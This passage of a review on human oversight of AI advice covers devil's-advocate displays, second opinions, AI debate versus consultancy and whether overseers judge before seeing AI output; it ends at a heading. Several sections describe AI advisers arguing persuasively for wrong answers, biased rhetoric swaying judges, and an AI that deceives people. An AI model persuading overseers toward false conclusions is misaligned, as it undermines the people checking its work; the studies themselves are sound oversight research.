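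Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, apply the idea to anchoring. In their account, someone who hears a suggested price for a car first tests whether it could be right, and so recalls facts that fit it. Those facts are still fresh when the person estimates the price, so the estimate ends up too close to the suggestion. Thinking of reasons why the suggestion is wrong brings other facts to mind. A warning doesn't have the same effect. Mussweiler and Strack cite research in which people who knew about anchoring and which way it would push them were no less susceptible.

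To test the remedy on experts, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some that he had been thinking of 2,800 German marks, and the others 5,000. Half of the experts had to say why his figure might be wrong before giving their own estimates, and the figure influenced them less.

Both figures were wrong. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one, so it made sense to move away from the suggested figure. An AI's recommendation is usually right, so reasons against it may pull the overseer away from the correct answer. The car experts also had to think of their own reasons, whereas a display supplies them and may save the overseer the mental effort that made the exercise work.

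### What the display argues against, and when

A devil's-advocate display can show arguments against the AI's recommendation, the overseer's own choice, or the majority view in a group of overseers. If the AI recommends stopping payments and a caseworker wants to continue them, arguments against the recommendation support the caseworker's choice. Showing arguments against that choice would instead support the AI's recommendation and could increase over-reliance.

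The designer also has to decide when the display should show objections. It could show them every time, when the overseer asks, when the overseer seems to trust the AI too much, or when another system disagrees with the AI.

An objection that appears every time gives no information about whether the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the AI recommends stopping or continuing payments on each of 1,000 claims and is wrong about 100. If the display shows an objection to all 1,000, a recommendation with an objection has a 10% chance of being wrong, which the caseworker already knew. The objection's weight of evidence is log(1/1), or zero.

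Now suppose a second model judges each recommendation independently, is right 80% of the time, and objects only when it disagrees. It objects to 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 180 of the 900 right ones. A recommendation with an objection then has a 31% chance of being wrong (80 of 260), and one without an objection has a 2.7% chance (20 of 740).

Even when a display always includes an objection, the objection's content can be useful. The distance to the employer is specific to this claim, and a caseworker may recognise it as a serious problem. But a language model can write a plausible objection to almost any decision. A caseworker who cannot tell strong objections from weak ones can only ignore them all or become more cautious about everything.

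### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a display that always shows an objection. They had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, received help from an AI, then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 90% of the items for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told participants which accuracy theirs had. People working alone would have been right about 80% of the time.

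The AI gave its help in one of three ways:

- As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted words for and against it.
- As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely, much like Miller's evaluative AI.
- As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice, and marked another category to consider. It did this even when it agreed with the participant.

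| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender significantly better than both others | Analyser best, but significantly better only than devil's advocate |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | Significantly fewer with devil's advocate than with analyser | Significantly fewer with analyser and devil's advocate than with recommender |
| Errors when the AI was right | Significantly fewer with recommender than with both others | More with devil's advocate |

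The devil's advocate tended to make people reject more of the AI's wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones. A stricter criterion for accepting the AI's view would have the same effect, with no improvement in d'. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose objections make people reject an extra 20% of wrong recommendations and an extra 10% of right ones. Over 1,000 decisions with a 90% accurate AI, the objections would prevent 20 errors and cause 90. With a 65% accurate AI, they would prevent 70 and cause 65.

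The devil's advocate also hid useful information about whether the AI agreed with the participant, because it objected to every choice, even those the AI shared. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and wrong answers were evenly split between the other two categories, a choice that the 90% accurate AI shared would be right almost 99% of the time.

The experiment had just over 20 people in each of its six groups, and the more accurate AI was wrong about only two of the 20 items, so the results are weak evidence of how people handled its errors. The objections were only highlighted words, and a written argument might work better. But participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of AI accuracy, which would be a problem in any workplace where people can turn it off.

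### Second opinions

A second opinion challenges the AI's recommendation only when the two disagree. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three experiments, in which a total of 1,280 people saw an AI's recommendation when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

In the first two experiments, some participants always saw a second opinion. They followed the AI less when it was wrong, but also less when it was right, and their accuracy did not clearly improve. In the first experiment, these changes were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often, and participants took longer to decide. The second experiment described the opinion as coming from either another person or another AI, and this made no difference.

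Lu and colleagues think the benefit was limited because the second opinion often disagreed with correct recommendations. This is hard to avoid when the AI is usually right. In the welfare example, 180 of the second model's 260 objections were to correct recommendations, even though its objections were informative. To benefit from them, the caseworker has to treat each one as a reason to check the claim rather than reverse the decision.

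The third experiment let some participants ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong recommendations than similar people who had no second opinions, and did not reject more correct ones. This happened only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for another view may also be more careful, and matching them with similar participants can't fully rule out that this explains the result.

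### When the objection is to the overseer's choice

An AI can argue for its own choice by explaining why the overseer's is worse. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The AI was right about 71% of the time. One group chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion, with an explanation of why it was better than their choice. Another group saw the suggestion and an ordinary explanation before choosing.

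When the AI was wrong, 59% of the first group's answers matched its suggestion, compared with 58% of the second group's. Earlier research had found that people follow fewer wrong suggestions if they make their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why people's own choices were inferior was persuasive enough to cancel that benefit. This is plausible, but no group chose first and then saw an ordinary explanation, so the experiment did not test it directly.

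Those percentages also overstate the AI's influence, because the researchers chose wrong suggestions that matched the mistakes laypeople were most likely to make. But the AI clearly did some harm. On the questions it got wrong, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

The explanations may have been persuasive because they were partly true. A worse exercise can still have an advantage, such as improving flexibility, and someone who reads only about that advantage may forget why they preferred something else. But people can learn from such comparisons. In a later test without AI, people who had chosen before seeing the comparison got 43% of answers right, compared with 32% for people who had never had AI help.

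Objections can also change minds when there is no error to find. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that a language model's counterarguments could reverse people's judgments in trolley dilemmas, which have no objectively correct answer. People who were less confident or found the dilemma harder were more likely to switch. An organisation therefore can't count changed decisions as evidence that a devil's-advocate display is working.

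### Devil's advocates in group discussions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, compared an advocate that challenged the AI with one that challenged the group's majority view. They put 350 people into 120 groups of two or three. Each group saw an AI's predictions, discussed eight real defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The researchers had trained the AI on data that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

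In four sets of groups, a language model argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied to people who defended the view it was attacking. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the interactive one that challenged the AI significantly improved accuracy. The published effect is 0.135 standard deviations, or probably five to seven percentage points. The evidence is weak because the p-value is 0.047 and the study compared each of the four versions with the control groups. Challenging the majority had no clear effect on accuracy, and no version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions.

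The advocate that only posted criticisms of the AI seemed to make groups follow the AI's correct predictions more often (p = 0.062). This could be chance, or it could be the effect Nemeth found with role-played dissent, where people respond to an objection by thinking of more reasons for the view it attacks. That effect would have helped groups when the AI was right.

The interactive advocate helped mainly with the kinds of defendant the AI had trained on. It did not reliably help with the kinds missing from the training data, where groups most needed a warning. The advocate had access to the AI's prediction but not to information about how the researchers had trained the AI. One advocate did ask whether the AI was biased against Black defendants, but a question without evidence gives a group little basis for deciding whether to trust the AI.

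Groups whose interactive advocate argued against the AI were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than control group members did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. The advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, repeated itself, and some groups decided to ignore it. A current model would argue better, but it would also be more persuasive when arguing against a correct prediction.

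A display that challenges the majority could also help when someone in the group has already noticed the AI's error but hesitates to say so. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an AI devil's advocate in groups with senior and junior members. One junior member said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted it was worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. Nemeth argues that a single dissenter, even a mistaken one, makes it easier for others to depart from the majority.

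### Objections timed to the overseer's trust

If constant objections make people too cautious, a system could object only when people are not cautious enough. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

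Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed some participants a counter-explanation whenever their trust was above 8. It gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, without completely rejecting its answer. At those moments, participants followed wrong advice 10–23% less, and what the researchers call total inappropriate reliance fell by 19–36%. (The paper's headline figure of up to 38% comes from showing people with low trust an explanation supporting the AI.) Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than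 with none. The written analyses that Li and colleagues tested likewise helped only when an algorithm chose which to show.

Total inappropriate reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow plus the share of right advice that they reject. Someone who accepts advice at random scores 100% whether they accept 70% of it (70% + 30%) or 40% (40% + 60%), so accepting less does not lower their total. A lower total is therefore evidence that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, though someone who starts out accepting nearly everything can also lower it a little just by becoming more cautious. This makes the experiment better evidence that objections can improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong than the studies of constant objections and second opinions, in which people made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other.

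These results are tentative because each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the analysis covered only problems where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. The counter-explanations may also have lowered some people's trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be fully comparable. In a separate experiment, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, even though they saw no counter-explanation. Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from the extra time.

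Objections would also be hard to time in a workplace. Overseers rarely learn the right answer immediately, and few would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how people and the AI had performed so far. Their best method for detecting high trust scored just under 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a system that relied on it would often object needlessly or fail to object when it should.

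Their last experiment suggests another possible trigger. A real language model answered each science question ten times and gave its most common answer. When a participant's trust was high, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one, so objections could appear only when the model's answers had differed. When trust was low, the system showed reasoning that supported the model's answer. At moments of low or high trust, total inappropriate reliance was 68.2% with this system and 83.5% without it. If people were equally prone to both kinds of mistake, those rates would correspond to a d' of about 0.8 with the system and 0.4 without it. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from objecting only when the model was unsure, but a system can detect differences among its own answers without any information about the overseer's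 trust.

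## Arguments for both answers

A devil's-advocate display argues against one answer, but an AI system can also make the best case for each possible answer and leave the choice to the overseer. In a debate, two AI advisers defend opposing answers before a human judge, who does not see which answer the system would have given by itself.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument unaided may still recognise it when an opposing debater points it out. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which gives the truthful side an advantage. Debate should also reduce anchoring and deference, because the judge has no recommendation to follow.

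Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that people who use AI often face a kind of consultancy already, since they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. But the models people use at work are rarely wrong half the time.

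### One question under both arrangements

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about American policy in the 1970s was true:

- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which significantly constrained the existing market.
- The United States paid for exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight, then changed its priorities after concluding that it was not viable.

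The researchers counted the first statement as correct. In the debate, two copies of the same model each wrote three speeches of up to 100 words. One copy argued that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973. The other argued that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. A judge who has heard of Concorde can now reject the second argument.

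In a consultancy, an adviser assigned the second statement would describe the failed research over three rounds, and the judge would ask questions between rounds. The judge might never hear about Concorde unless they thought to ask whether any supersonic airliner had flown.

The "wrong" statement is partly true, because the American government funded the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971. The 1973 ban also came three years before Concorde's first commercial flights, so it is odd to say it constrained an existing market. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them, so some judges may have reasoned well and still got the answer "wrong".

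### From 41% to 58%

The full study had 507 participants in five experiments and covered ten scientific and technological topics. In the debate and consultancy groups, people chose between two statements, read or took part in the session, and chose again.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 to 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 to 73 |

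In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, 16 people switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate.

But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group gave 53 correct answers, compared with an average of 46 from guessing, and chance could easily produce that difference (p is about 0.14 on a rough calculation). The two groups also finished only nine points apart, which could be chance too. The improvement is statistically significant because the debate group started so low.

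The participants' low starting point depended partly on whom the researchers included. Before the main question, participants stated a general belief, such as whether humans had developed supersonic aircraft. To get roughly equal numbers with true and false beliefs, the researchers randomly removed people from the larger group where the mix was uneven. In the debate group, people with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those with the false belief from 20.0% to 44.4%. If 80% of the sample had held the true belief, the overall figure at the same rates would have risen from about 53% to 65%.

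When accuracy starts very low, confusion alone could also raise it. If people who were right 20% of the time became unsure and guessed, their accuracy would rise to 50%. But confusion would also have pulled the better-informed group down towards 50%, and their accuracy rose slightly. This suggests that the debates conveyed some real information, although neither group's change was significant on its own.

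### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining judges. They formed 72 groups, each of three people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting produced only two more correct groups (47 instead of 45), which is weak evidence that confidence should count.

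The researchers formed these groups after collecting the answers, so the members never spoke to each other. Voting can help even without discussion. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so voting can lower accuracy on questions that mislead most people.

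Discussion had no such benefit in a separate experiment, where people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups. Their accuracy barely changed during the discussion (63.0% to 62.2%), while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Judges' confidence straight after a debate was still a useful signal of whether they were right. In the pooled experiments, judges were right 61% of the time, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for a closer check.

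### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where people had strong opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. The AI advisers had relevant sources and cited them, and participants could question either side.

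| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

This is stronger evidence for debate than the 507-person study, because judges began above chance and finished well above it. Debate also helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 among sceptics, though the second figure could be due to chance. An analysis that allowed for repeated judgments by the same people did not clearly show that the groups differed (p = 0.13).

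Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

Access to sources may be one reason the results were better here. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. In some of the most successful earlier experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Rahman and colleagues cite one such experiment in which non-experts reached 88% accuracy.

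### An adviser that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used an AI that was wrong much less often. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their initial answers were right only 55% of the time. They then questioned a language model, knowing that it was usually but not always correct. The researchers had obtained the model's own answers in advance, and these were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

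Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who copied the model's answers would have scored 75%. Participants who didn't read the arguments scored significantly below that 75%, and those who read them didn't exceed it.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong. They found no matching loss on the questions it got right. If there was no such loss, the four-point overall difference would correspond to about 16 points on the questions it got wrong.

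However, people did not detect an error in some of their successes on those questions. They reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and did not openly contradict itself afterwards.

People who read both arguments had a worse Brier score than people who had not (0.376 against 0.329). Those who had not read them were more confident in the model's answers, which usually helped their score because the model was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have hurt their score.

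### What debate has to beat

These studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. If a consultant is wrong half the time, following its advice is no better than guessing. If an adviser is right three times out of four, a judge who always agrees scores 75%. To beat that score, a debate has to help judges find the adviser's errors without persuading them to reject too many correct answers.

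Rahman and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Combining their published figures by whether the consultant was right gives:

| | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, judges' expected accuracy is

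0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

This is about 61% when q is 0.5, 72% when it is 0.75 and 79% when it is 0.9. Judges who saw a debate were right 70% of the time, so consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right in about 70% of cases.

The calculation assumes that an adviser's reliability doesn't affect how people respond to each argument. They would probably agree more often with an adviser they knew to be right 90% of the time. An AI that is sincerely mistaken might also mislead people more than one that researchers have told to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, although their arguments against those positions tended to get higher ratings for quality.

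Deference explains only part of debate's advantage in the COVID-19 study. The consultancy judges' d', which measures how well they told a right consultant from a wrong one, was about 0.67. With the same d' and no tendency to agree with the consultant, they would have been right about 63% of the time instead of 60%. The debate judges were right 70% of the time, so hearing from the other side seems to have also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

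Testing oversight with a consultant that is wrong half the time is reasonable if the concern is an AI that deceives people, or a type of case the AI often gets wrong. It also gives researchers enough errors to study. For a hospital or welfare office choosing a display for a reliable system, the fairer comparison is with an adviser that chooses its own answer, and with the AI's accuracy when nobody checks it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a method such as debate had beaten a leading model that chose its own answer.

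Researchers should also include a baseline of people working without AI. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 people saw an AI's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, and about 74% of their final answers were correct. A separate group of ten people with web search but no AI got 73% correct.

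### False balance

Suppose nearly all the evidence in the welfare case favours continuing the payments. A debate still gives equal space to the arguments for stopping and continuing them. The caseworker may conclude that the decision is close, even though the only evidence for stopping the payments is a matching name, and the dates of birth differ.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, provide some indirect evidence of this problem. They had 80 people judge hard-to-check claims. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with a one-sided explanation, another saw its arguments for and against the claim without a verdict, and a third saw passages from Wikipedia. The table splits the results by whether the verdict in the one-sided explanation was right, and gives d' and c for rejecting that verdict.

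| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Arguments for both answers greatly reduced over-reliance compared with the one-sided explanation, but d' hardly changed. People became more willing to reject ChatGPT's verdict without getting better at telling when it was wrong. At these rates, showing both arguments produces more correct answers than the one-sided explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, and ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. People had the highest d' with the passages, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with the one-sided explanation.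 Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Seeing a debate didn't help Google DeepMind's raters either.

Sometimes ChatGPT argued badly for the wrong side, which gave people a useful clue. When asked to defend a false claim, it occasionally just said that the claim was false. At other times it made up facts. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he actually ranked fifth. ChatGPT asserted that he was third, and some people believed it. Newer models may argue for false claims more skilfully, so overseers cannot count on a weak argument to reveal the wrong answer.

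A display could avoid some false balance by letting the second adviser agree with the first. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming and logic problems with weaker AI models as judges. One model proposed a solution and a critic said whether it agreed. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic helped the judge assess solutions more accurately, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones.

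The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. A proposal followed by one honest critique would take few resources to test on human overseers, but they too might accept the critic's claims without checking them.

### When the better arguer wins

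The more skilful side might win a debate even if it is wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Each of 369 people read one debate, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit common biases, without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever side was right.

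The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. However, they did not tailor the arguments to individual readers, which might have strengthened the effect. People who identified the manipulated side were less likely to favor it (48% versus 63%), but only 30% identified it.

Speaking order may matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found an advantage for the second speaker instead. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having both sides write at the same time and producing a second version of each debate with the order reversed.

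Liu and colleagues also found that judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave explanations. The judges who focused on evidence may already have been more careful readers. Still, the result fits Si and colleagues' conclusion that reading the original passages is slower but more reliable than reading ChatGPT's explanations. A debate display could attach the relevant record to each claim, so the welfare caseworker could compare the two dates of birth as well as the two arguments.

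## Whether the AI's view comes before or after the overseer's own

Most of the displays described so far could appear before or after the overseer reaches an answer. A caseworker who has already compared the two dates of birth will read a recommendation to stop the payments differently from one who hasn't opened the file.

### Four possible orders

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs in time |
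|---|---|---|
| AI first: the caseworker sees the recommendation and the file together | Access to the AI's help on every claim | Usually the least |
| Human first: the caseworker records a decision, sees the AI's and may revise | The caseworker's first judgment from anchoring | A full judgment on every claim, then a second look |
| On request: the AI's answer appears only if the caseworker asks | The caseworker from unwanted advice | Little, unless the caseworker asks often |
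| Separate judgments: the caseworker and the AI decide without seeing each other's answers, and someone compares them | Both judgments | A full judgment on every claim, plus someone's time on each disagreement |

Recording the overseer's answer before showing the AI's also makes oversight easier to measure. Researchers call the sequence of answer, advice and revision the judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that they measure reliance on the AI by the difference between the first and revised answers. The welfare office could compare the two answers to see whether a caseworker spotted an error unaided and then deferred to the AI. If the caseworker sees the AI's answer first, an approval looks the same whether or not the caseworker examined the claim.

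### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision with a step that makes people think, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

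Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others faced one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the picture.

| | Right ingredient removed, all meals | Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
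| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Cognitive forcing didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting for the AI's view or having to ask for it.

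Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort when the task was to choose both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement. It helped them and other participants about equally in finding the ingredient to remove.

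A lighter form of cognitive forcing shows people only part of the explanation for a suggestion. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people.

### Judging defendants with a faulty AI

In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. They see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

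They tested the effect of reversing the order. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave assessments that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen the assessment, only 43% of their final decisions were right. The gap between 43% and 37% could easily be due to chance.

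Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's answer, while 32 ended with the right answer and 32 chose "medium". The AI's wrong assessment therefore mostly made people less sure. In a real office, that could still be useful if an uncertain rating led someone to look at the case again.

When the AI was right, people did better if they saw its assessment before judging. Of the people who saw it first, 63% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it.

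A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, confirmed only part of this. The AI's wrong assessments again pulled people's judgments away from the evidence, by about ten points on a 100-point scale, but its correct ones no longer made a clear difference. The order did not affect final decisions. About 30% of each group were right in all three cases where they had to confirm or modify a wrong assessment. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that the human judge first, but suggest that a third party settle disagreements with the AI.

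### Where a summary appears

Order also affects how much an AI's summary sways people. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products sold on Amazon. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then after each of two further steps. Half read an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. The researchers made the summaries clearly positive or clearly negative, so a summary could contradict the reviews.

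The summary moved attitudes to the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Anchoring alone would not explain this, because the reviews could change opinions people had formed from the summary, while the summary did much less to change opinions they had formed from the reviews.

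Participants also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. An organisation therefore can't rely on overseers to report that the AI has swayed them. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether either order led to better decisions.

### Holding on to a first answer

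People who answer before seeing the AI's view may keep their answer even when the AI is right. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers first, and after seeing the AI's assessments, they revised only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

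The AI was right about 94% of the findings, and these eight radiologists were right about 90%. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so either the AI or the radiologist was right in each disagreement, and the figures imply that it was the AI in about two-thirds of them. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.

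Independence did help when the AI was wrong. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, the two groups scored as follows:

| | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

At these rates, seeing the AI's view first leads to more correct answers if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. The samples are small, and overall accuracy was almost identical, at 91% with the AI first and 90% with it second. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not noticeably slow radiologists down.

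Other people revise their first answers much more readily. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, both before and after seeing advice from a language model. When their first bean estimate differed from the model's, they moved at least slightly towards the model's 80% of the time and adopted it almost completely 33% of the time.

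Confidence may explain some of the difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own, and 36% if they were most confident. Experienced radiologists were probably surer of their answers than people guessing at beans. Keeping a confident answer makes sense if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but Bo, Wan and Anderson found that people's confidence sometimes rose more when they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they judged it correctly.

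Everyone in their experiment answered before seeing the model's advice, so it can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that answering first is not enough to make people choose correctly between their own answer and the model's. On the logic questions, where the advice was right half the time, accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had given the right answer whenever either they or the model had it.

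The researchers also tested three additions to the advice:

- a reminder to verify it;
- highlighting of words the model was unsure about;
- reasoning that left people to work out the recommended answer themselves.

On the logic questions, the highlighting and the missing answer helped people resist wrong advice, but Bo and colleagues could not show that either helped them tell good advice from bad. Only the reminder helped them do so, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing several additions). On the bean estimates, leaving out the answer also made people ignore more good advice.

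What the AI shows after the person's first answer also matters, because explaining why that answer was worse may cancel the benefit of answering first.

### Mammography aids that wait for a question

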